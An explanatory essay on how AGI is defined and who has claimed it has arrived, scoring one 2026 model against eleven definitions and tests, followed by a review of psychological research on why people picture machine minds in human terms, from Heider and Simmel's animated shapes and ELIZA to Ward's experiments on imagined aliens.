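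Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the AI researcher Peter Norvig were early to claim that AGI had arrived. Their 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, based the claim on LLMs' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. "We got AGI when we started to have language", he tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says LLMs don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

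His claim is about how general the models are, not how capable, and he grants that the first LLMs were barely articulate. Google DeepMind placed the chatbots of 2023 at the first level of its Levels of AGI, "Emerging AGI", so it saw much the same thing in them but declined to call that level AGI. That same year, Microsoft researchers claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that their critics largely agreed about what the model had done and disputed only whether it counted as general intelligence.

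In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego wrote in *Nature* that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*).

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has twice declared that AGI has arrived. The first time was in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on March 22, 2026. Fridman described AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and asked how many years away it was. "I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang then added a caveat: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He had in mind an AI agent that creates an app that is popular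 for a couple of months and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could meet this standard with one lucky product, so meeting it would show very little about the breadth of the agent's abilities.

Huang's second claim was about a particular model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On September 6, three days after its release, he wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that gave the number as 300,000. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does, which is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

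OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been less definite. In spring 2026 he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there", as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports. He expected a system with jagged abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. At a briefing on September 3, he said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but is leaving users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

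Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it, or the next one. OpenAI had originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that it was a detail whether memories are in the model's weights or in notes it writes to itself. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. That standard is considerably easier to meet than one that requires a model to improve itself permanently.

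AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence in his September statement.

### Judging machines as people judge one another

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They look for both breadth, meaning abilities in fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those fields. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They place leading LLMs on the first two tiers and note that few humans reach the third.

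Chen and colleagues mainly argue that machines should be judged the same way as people. People infer intelligence in one another from conversation, behaviour and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head to check for real understanding. Chen and colleagues answer most objections by pointing to people with the same fault. For example, people have false memories, much as LLMs make things up. To the objection that LLMs need far more examples than a child, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays just as well as one who took a year.

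This argument works well against demands that nobody makes of people, such as knowing everything. It is less convincing when a system has several faults at once. One person may have a poor memory, another may learn slowly and a third may be unable to move, and all three are plainly intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a system with all three limitations would be. The argument also assumes that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody does, a view close to LeCun's.

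In their reply about autonomy, they accept that LLMs don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle could certainly be intelligent, but it would not be AGI under OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems", or under Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which requires "autonomous self-control".

The philosopher Daniel Story raises a similar difficulty about bodies in the comments on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues say it is anthropocentric to insist that AGI must be able to move, since people would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent. Story replies that the definition itself was anthropocentric, because it was based on what humans can do, and humans can control their bodies. The alien might be intelligent without having *general* intelligence in this sense. Chen and colleagues could answer that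 movement is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for the exception. Either answer would preserve their conclusion by choosing a definition that leaves movement out, but it would not show that someone who prefers Nilsson's employment test, which includes movement, is biased.

#### The look-up table

In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes the more basic objection that intelligence cannot simply be a matter of behaviour. A large enough look-up table could hold a sensible reply to everything a person might type. It would behave exactly like an intelligent system, but all the intelligence would belong to whoever wrote the entries.

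No one could build such a table. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^1477 possible messages of 1,000 characters, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin says the size is beside the point because the example is about what intelligence means. He is right about the example's purpose, but Chen and colleagues use behaviour mainly as evidence, and the size matters for that. If a table is physically impossible, anyone who receives sensible replies to thousands of unexpected questions can be sure that a table isn't producing them. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which he needs to show.

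His argument about evidence is better. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more closely if they know that the shelves contain convincing fakes. In the same way, a good answer means less from a system trained to produce good answers. Solving a textbook problem is weaker evidence of understanding in an LLM than in a student, because the LLM may have read the solution. This is a fair reason to treat machines differently, but it applies less the more a problem differs from the training data. Astra's success in unfamiliar games is therefore better evidence than its exam results.

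#### The known mechanism

*Nature* later published replies to the essay. In one of them, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between people and LLMs is lopsided. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, and we have no explanation of human cognitive behaviour that rivals intelligence. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens, the small pieces of text a model handles. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do without mentioning intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

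No machine could meet this condition, because every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, Vannacci's rule would also seem to imply that humans had stopped being intelligent, or had never been.

In rough terms, a machine passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something its designers cannot explain through its design. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the test in 2001. A looser version would ask whether anyone can currently explain how a system reached a particular answer. Some LLMs may already pass the Lovelace Test, because knowing that a model predicts tokens does not explain why it predicted the steps of a correct proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* essay, says in Johnson's article that researchers built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". The test is a rather odd measure,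 since a machine could fail it simply because its designers had learned more about how it works.

#### Whether the abilities hold up

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also replied in *Nature*, and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores with flexible competence, because the scores may drop when conditions change modestly. They give the example of medical models that remained accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests the models weren't relying on those inputs.

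They also describe a comparison of how people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict using different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, but the models tended to answer confidently, even when explicitly told that the evidence was uncertain.

A human-level system doesn't have to be human-like, so using different criteria would not matter in itself. The overconfidence is a problem, though, because someone who relies on a source needs to know when the judgment is shaky. A model that cannot convey this does the job worse than a person.

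Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also say that defining AGI by economically useful work is a recent departure from its original meaning, but Gubrud's 1997 definition and Nilsson's 2005 employment test were both about work. Their complaint that models fail outside familiar tests predates Astra, whose results on private games are evidence against this, at least for small problems with clear goals.

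### What would convince the doubters

Marcus committed himself to a specific standard in December 2024, when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require expert ability, and four are near the limit of what anyone can do. AI systems have until the end of 2027, and a panel of judges will decide whether they succeed. Developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and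 Brundage will give $20,000 if it fails.

Three of the ten tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. A system that did only the other seven would fall one short of the eight it needs, so the bet requires at least one achievement that almost no human has managed. That doesn't make the bet unfair, because the two men agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality. A system that managed seven might still be general, just as most people are general without having done any of these three things.

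The list is lenient in another respect, because it leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. This was partly because the two men didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware. A system could therefore win the bet for Brundage and still fail the coffee test.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, cares more about how a system learns. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system could learn from far less than the whole internet and would be "much more compact than us." This directly contradicts the argument about the two chess masters. Chen and colleagues measure the skill a system ends up with, while Bach measures what it needed to acquire that skill, which is much closer to Chollet's approach. But Bach wants a machine that learns and reasons much better than people do. A machine that learned exactly as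 efficiently as a bright child would fail his test, so the test is a poor measure of human-level intelligence, though it may suit the machine he would like to build.

Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. A machine that could do all of an accomplished researcher's work would be a strong candidate for AGI, but Goertzel doesn't say that Astra can do everything he can, and the creative spark is apparently an exception. His remark is also about only his own work, and another user might well find that Astra does things they could never have done, such as proving a theorem.

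### One model under eleven definitions

On September 10, 2026, AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and noted that none was generally accepted. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, also according to OpenAI. Without human scores on the same tests, these figures don't show how close Astra is to human level.

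AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny.

The table below applies eleven definitions and tests to Astra, using the results AGI Society collected and the claims above. "Not tested" means the available results are too narrow to decide.

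| Definition or test | What it requires | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as a person in typed conversation | Results from earlier GPT models | Probably met |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Do tasks beyond its direct training | Plays unfamiliar games and works in many fields | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth like an individual person's | Strong results in mathematics, science and programming | Met, if movement doesn't count |
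| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Separate benchmarks, with no full comparison | Not tested |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Not tested |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn new games as efficiently as people | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Largely met, but not proof of AGI |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Mixed results on computer-based work | Not shown |
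| Employment test | Be able to do the jobs people do for pay | No trials across a range of jobs | Not tested |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | None, and it would need a robot body | Not tested |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Some progress on games and formal proofs | Undecided |
| Bach | Learn from less than people read | Needed far more text than any person reads | Not met |

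Astra does best under definitions based on conversation and on a broad range of intellectual work. It does worst under Bach's, which is based on how much a system needs in order to learn. Most of the other definitions are undecided because nobody has run the necessary tests, including the employment test, which matters most to anyone worried about jobs. People can therefore claim or deny that AGI has arrived without contradicting any measurement.

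ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI, according to The Next Web (2026). AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, and that the "general" in AGI probably means "there will never be a single test".

Aguilera Briones carried out a similar exercise before Astra's release. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on performance, but not under those based on levels, psychological testing or learning efficiency. He could not judge it under the economic definitions because he lacked data on whether AI was replacing labour. He alone did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry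 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra's results would probably change his verdict on learning efficiency.

He suggests that AGI may resemble what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Gallie's examples came from politics, art and morality, where calling something "art" or "democratic" both describes it and praises it. People argue about such words indefinitely, because no description can settle whether the thing deserves the praise. "Intelligent" is also a compliment, which explains why Agüera y Arcas and Bach can agree on how much text an LLM has read and still disagree about AGI. Gallie's idea applies less well to the dispute between Chen and Marcus, since tests under new conditions could show which of them is right about the systems' reliability.

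### The AI effect

Many people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized this tendency, called the AI effect: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

The Turing test is a recent example. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people for decades considered passing it nearly impossible and a strong sign of AGI. In 2025, researchers had people chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, then guess which was human. The participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, but few people concluded that AGI had arrived.

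The AI effect arises partly because a method often looks unimpressive once someone understands it. A chess program seems brilliant until its programmer explains that it searches millions of positions. Vannacci turns this reaction into a rule by treating a known mechanism as a reason not to speak of intelligence at all.

But critics are sometimes right to demand a harder test after a machine passes the old one. People choose a test because they think only a general intelligence could pass it, and they can be wrong. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges in one contest by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. The sensible conclusion was that short conversations with gullible judges are a weak test. Chess also turned out not to require general intelligence, a possibility that Newell, Shaw and Simon had allowed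 for in 1958.

The best way to avoid moving the goalposts is to state a criterion before machines can meet it and say what would follow if they did. Marcus and Brundage have done this, and so did ARC Prize when it launched ARC-AGI-3.

Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. Musser notes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance, to keep them apart, whereas leading AI companies now try to collapse it. For example, the consultancy Forrester announces in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the first of four stages has arrived. This stage, "competent AGI", works "within a specific domain under close supervision", which most people would call narrow AI. By contrast, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the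 field, expected in 1970 a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. A declaration could therefore have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models, so the two companies had opposite interests in how AGI was defined.

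In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial threshold, which defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. This is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure intelligence, because a narrow system could meet it by being extremely good at one lucrative task.

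OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. But its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Verification would also end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI still had something to gain from it.

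By September 2026, the clause seems to have been dropped. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that AGI was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement", and Brockman did not correct him. If so, Brockman could welcome the AGI era without starting a contractual dispute with OpenAI's largest partner.

### Hype, and the case for a vague goal

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the vagueness of AGI is useful to the people who promote it. Ordinary technology hype rises quickly and collapses when the product disappoints. What he calls "deep hype" lasts much longer, because it promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, and nobody can check that promise now. A drug like insulin either works or doesn't, but AGI is so loosely defined that investors can change what they expect from it and carry on after a disappointment.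 He connects this to venture capital, which backs risky companies in the hope of enormous returns, and to a political programme that opposes democratic regulation of technology.

This is a plausible account of why people invest in a goal that nobody has defined, but it doesn't show that the goal is unreachable. The goal was also vague before the money arrived. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, when funding was scarce, anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase". The claims of 2026 don't fit the theory well either, because once somebody says that AGI is here, the promise is no longer about the distant future and other people can test the product. But they can do so only if the person making the claim says what AGI means, which Huang did not do in September.

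Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues make a more practical criticism in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025). They argue that using the same word makes researchers seem to agree when they want different things. They also argue that it encourages bad science, since an experiment cannot clearly succeed or fail at reaching an undefined target. Choosing which abilities matter is partly a political decision, and they object that talk of AGI presents it as a technical one and excludes most of the people affected. They would prefer researchers to pursue many different, specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

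The usual reply is that a goal can be vague and still useful. Biologists have made much progress without agreeing on a definition of life. In the early 2000s, researchers dissatisfied with narrow systems began using "AGI" as a name for what they wanted instead. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies that made AGI their goal, later built some of the most general systems in existence. The term's vagueness evidently didn't stop them, though they might have done the same under another name.

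This reply works best when the goal is far away. In 2002, almost any definition of AGI would have sent researchers in the same direction, away from programs that could do only one thing. But in 2026, a team that wants to pass the coffee test needs robots, a team that accepts Bach's standard needs a way to learn from much less data, and a team that follows OpenAI's Charter may be content with a costly model that does office work well.

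## Why do people picture machine minds in human terms?

Researchers define AGI by comparison with humans partly because humans are the most general intelligence anyone knows. People also tend to picture a machine's mind as a human one, with motives and feelings, even when they aren't trying to define or measure anything. Psychologists have found that people readily see minds in things that move or talk in certain ways, and that people trying to invent something new usually start from something they already know.

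### Shapes with motives

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film of a large triangle, a small triangle and a small circle. The shapes moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, and the others described living beings, usually people. One student wrote that a man had arranged to meet a girl, but she arrived with another man.

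The shapes had no faces or voices, so movement alone was enough to suggest characters. But Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to look like chasing and fighting, so the result doesn't show that people see a mind in everything that moves. It also doesn't show that the students believed the triangles had feelings, because a story about a jealous man is a much easier way to describe the film than a list of positions and angles.

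*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of why people anthropomorphize. One is that humans evolved in groups, where it helped to guess what others wanted and would do next. Another, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that people evolved to detect other agents too readily, because mistaking a bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. Barrett's explanation fits a sudden noise in the dark better than a long conversation with a computer, which leaves plenty of time to correct a false alarm.

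### ELIZA

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, one of the first conversational programs. ELIZA searched each sentence the user typed for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one and applied a rule attached to it. One rule looked for "you" followed by some other words and then "me". If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA could put "hate" into a ready-made question and reply "What makes you think I hate you?" When it found no keyword, it used a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had mentioned earlier.

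The best-known version of Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, so they supplied much of the intelligence themselves.

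Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, tried the program and soon asked him to leave the room. It disturbed him that a simple program could affect sensible people so quickly. The "ELIZA effect" now refers to reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. The story is only an anecdote, though, and the secretary may have wanted privacy only because she was typing something personal.

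### Three things that make it more likely

People anthropomorphize some things much more than others, and some people do it more than others. In 2007 the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain these differences: readily available knowledge of humans, the wish to predict and control, and the wish for company. They meant the theory to cover a wide range of cases, and in *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) they give the examples of wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes.

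People know a great deal about being human and almost nothing about being anything else, so they apply what they know whenever it seems to fit. *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* describes an experiment that varied how human-like an alien was. Four groups of participants read about a meeting between a human and an alien, and a fifth read about a similar meeting between two humans. They then rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the alien had a belief and that it could feel pain. Participants were more willing to attribute feeling to the alien when the story gave it human-like behaviour, and more willing still when it also had human-like physical features.

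Psychologists call the second factor "effectance motivation", a term that *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces to a 1959 paper by White. Treating something as a person with intentions gives people a way to predict what it will do. In one study, people with a strong need for control were more likely to anthropomorphize animals that behaved unpredictably. That is only a correlation, but later experiments by Waytz and others varied how predictable a device seemed, and people saw more of a mind in the less predictable ones.

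The third factor is the wish for company. When researchers asked people about pets they knew well, lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to the animals. This is also a correlation, and another possible explanation is that lonely people spend more time with the pet and notice more about it.

An AI system that talks could trigger all three, because it uses human language, often does things its users didn't expect, and is available for company at any hour. Hawley (2019) suggests in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* that people are more likely to anthropomorphize a system when they don't know in detail how it works, or when it surprises them, as some of AlphaGo's moves did.

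Hawley's own experience suggests that technical knowledge only partly stops people from seeing machines in human terms. Hawley, a physicist who was usually quick to correct others for anthropomorphizing machines, cheered on a small neural network as it learned to add binary numbers. Hawley had never reacted this way to ordinary equation-solving programs, although they also improve their answers step by step. Hawley then reproduced the network's calculations in a large spreadsheet. The enthusiasm faded somewhat, mostly because the work was tedious, but much of it had returned when Hawley showed the program to students two years later.

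Culture also affects how people picture machine minds. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and others, who showed people examples of humans interacting with robots and asked how plausible various interpretations were. Among East Asian participants, those who believed more strongly in spirits in nature and objects were more inclined to attribute thought to the robots, but not emotion. Among Western participants, it was the reverse. Because the habit of attributing human traits to machines varies in this way, it is unlikely to be purely a reflex.

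### Animals from another planet

These studies all gave people something to react to, such as a film, an animal or a robot. Someone who imagines a superintelligence has to invent it. The closest laboratory equivalent is inventing an alien, which people also do for pleasure. In *Imagining the Alien*, Djorgovski (2026) describes imagining life on other planets, especially intelligent life, as a long-running theme in human culture.

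Kujundzic's *The Role of Mental Variation in Cognitive Science* describes the psychologist Thomas Ward's first experiment on how people imagine alien animals, which Ward presented in 1991. He asked fifty college students to imagine a planet similar to Earth in size, terrain and climate, then draw an animal that lived there. They also answered questions about its diet, habitat, senses and limbs, because a drawing may not show everything. A large majority of the animals had matching left and right halves, at least one major sense organ and at least one major kind of limb. Students who drew a second member of the same species were likely to change only its size.

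In experiments that Ward published in 1994 as *Structured Imagination*, people invented animals for a distant planet. They gave the animals eyes, legs and symmetrical bodies, even when Ward told them to use their wildest imagination.

Ward's team later repeated the task with 71 students and a planet that was "very different from Earth". The students had to label the animal's main parts and draw it clearly enough for a stranger to recognise it from the picture. The results were similar to those of 1994:

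| Feature | Share of animals that had it |
|---|---|
| At least one familiar sense organ (eyes, ears, nose or mouth) | 99% |
| At least one familiar limb (arms, legs, wings or fins) | 97% |
| Bilateral symmetry | 91% |

### Copy, then alter

Ward explains these results with what he calls the path of least resistance. Inventing an animal from nothing is hard, so people usually think of a particular animal they know, copy its features, and change some of them to suit the task.

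The 71 students provided some evidence for this. After handing in their drawings, they wrote down what had influenced them, and 45 named at least one particular Earth animal. Ward's team had also asked 30 other students to list the first 20 animals that came to mind. The first group had more often used animals that came to mind easily, as measured by how often they appeared in those lists, as starting points (a correlation of 0.67, leaving out humans). How typical an animal seemed to people made no difference.

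Another experiment shows the second step, alteration, more clearly. The team asked 135 students to invent a tool for intelligent aliens, and told about half of them that the aliens had no limbs. Although this could have made hammers and saws useless as models, 72% of these students still started from a tool on Earth, compared with 64% of the others. They mostly adapted the tools by changing the handle. Only 23% of their tools had a handle, compared with 73% in the other group, and 39% had a mouthpiece instead.

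The theory doesn't explain everything. About a third of the students in the animal experiment did not mention relying on any Earth animal. Their aliens scored higher for originality (4.34 out of 7, compared with 3.18), but were about as likely as the rest to be symmetrical and have familiar senses and limbs. These students may have copied an animal without noticing, or they may have used a general idea of what animals are like, in which case copying a particular example is only part of the explanation. Hybrid creatures raise a related problem, discussed by Shen and Gil (2023) in *How to Build a Hybrid*. They do not come from any single familiar creature, so people must have some other way of building them. Shen and Gil propose that people follow five abstract patterns, defined by properties such as parts, symmetry and spatial orientation. People's imagination would still be structured, but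 by rules for combining things.

The students may also have been right. Nobody knows what alien animals look like, but eyes have evolved many times on Earth, and most mobile animals are symmetrical. A biologist might draw much the same creature after careful thought. Ward's experiments show that people's inventions are predictable, but they do not show that those inventions are mistaken.

### What loosens the habit

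Some instructions reduce people's reliance on what they know, though not by much. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) asked one group to invent creatures as "wildly different" from Earth animals as possible. These creatures were as likely as a control group's to be symmetrical and to have standard senses and limbs, but they varied more in the details, especially the number of sense organs and limbs.

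A third group was free to imagine any "things" that might live on another planet, not just animals, and nobody initially asked them for a drawing. Significantly more of them invented creatures without the standard features, but 75% still gave their creatures standard senses and limbs. The word "animal" therefore explains some of the original result but not most of it.

Ward's team compared instructions again with 203 students who invented fruit for another planet. They scored the fruit for originality from 1 to 7.

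| Instruction | Relied on a fruit from Earth | Average originality |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 66% | 2.57 |
| Be as creative as possible | 62% | 3.12 |
| Use your wildest imagination, and don't feel bound by fruit on Earth | 48% | 3.16 |

Asking people to be creative made their fruit more original but hardly changed their starting point. They seem to have altered the same apples and oranges more. The starting point changed only when people were told outright that they didn't have to follow Earth's example, and even then nearly half of them followed it. The Next Web (2015) reports a less direct method, in which students who believed they were drawing an alien for someone else's story scored a third higher for creativity than those who thought it was for their own.

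### What happens when the alien is intelligent

In the animal experiment, only one of the 30 students who listed animals included humans, since people don't normally call themselves animals. But 12 of the 71 who invented an alien said they had based it on a human, more than for any other species. Ward's team suggests that imagining another planet leads people to contrast life on Earth with life elsewhere, rather than people with animals, so humans become one of the available models. They also suggest an alternative, that people may organise their whole idea of animals around themselves.

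In a separate experiment that comes closer to machine minds, Ward's team asked students which attributes distinguish humans from other animals and how central each is to being human. Other students then drew aliens that were supposed to have some of these attributes. The aliens had more human-looking bodies when they had an attribute that people considered central, such as intelligence, emotional complexity or opposable thumbs. Intelligence doesn't require a human body; an octopus can open a jar. The students apparently associated intelligence with humans and then copied human features that had nothing to do with intelligence.

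People may imagine a superior mind in the same way as the hammer with a mouthpiece, by altering something familiar just enough to meet the stated requirement. If so, they will probably start with a person, perhaps the cleverest one they can think of. They will then change what the task mentions, so that the mind thinks faster, remembers everything and never sleeps. They will leave everything else as it was, including perhaps ambition, pride or boredom.

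People don't have to think this way, and a third of Ward's students said nothing to suggest that they did. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares it with the best human brains, which makes it easy for readers to start from a human brain.

### Fluent language as a sign of a mind

Until recently, anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person. Descartes argued that neither a machine nor an animal could use words appropriately in every situation, as people can, and he considered this the only reliable outward sign of thought. Turing also proposed using conversation to judge machines. LLMs now produce new and appropriate sentences on almost any subject, whether or not anything in them resembles human thought, so conversation no longer reliably indicates a person.

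Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind text because it is coherent, responds to what the reader said, expresses emotion or refers to itself as "I". Ordinary pareidolia is seeing a face in a cloud or an electrical socket. Someone can know that a socket has no face and still see one, and Freire and colleagues suspect that knowing a chatbot is a program often doesn't stop people from seeing a mind in it. They don't claim that every attribution of a mental ability to a machine is wrong. A face in a cloud is always an illusion, but some of the abilities that people see in an LLM may be real, so the analogy shouldn't be used to decide in advance whether they are.

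Everyday grammar may reinforce the habit of picturing machine minds in human terms. People write "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", although "says" normally describes a speaker who means something by the words. Freire and colleagues think this could strengthen anthropomorphism but might not be enough to cause it.

Freire and colleagues also discuss a claim by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with an LLM. They reply that LLMs can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might only produce a stronger ELIZA effect. The second reply has some merit, but a program that answers a thousand varied questions well gives more evidence of some real ability than one that turns statements into questions.

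Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied which features of an LLM's text make it seem human. They tracked 14 human-like behaviours in multi-turn conversations and checked their measurements in a study with 1,101 people. The models showed similar behaviours, mainly using the first person and building a relationship with the user, for example through empathy. Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several turns, so testing a model with one question at a time would miss much of what makes people treat it as a companion.

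How many people think AI systems have minds depends heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of 300 American adults rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience above the bottom of the scale. In a nationally representative American survey from 2023, only one in five said that some existing AI was sentient. The two results are compatible because the first includes anyone who wasn't certain that the answer was no.

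People can also attribute one part of a mind to a machine without the rest. Psychologists distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. Someone who says a chess program is planning an attack attributes agency to it, but probably doesn't think it will feel pain if it loses.

### Tools, thieves and robots

In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for metaphors for AI, rather than asking about minds directly. They collected more than 12,000 responses over 12 months, identified 20 common metaphors, and used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each response made AI seem. Over the year, the human-likeness score rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%. People's trust in AI and willingness to use it also varied with how warm and human-like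 their metaphors were.

People can use a metaphor without believing it literally. Someone who calls AI a thief may only mean that companies trained it on other people's work without paying. The rise in human-likeness could also have occurred because the products were getting better at conversation. Even so, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will stop anthropomorphizing AI once they get used to it.

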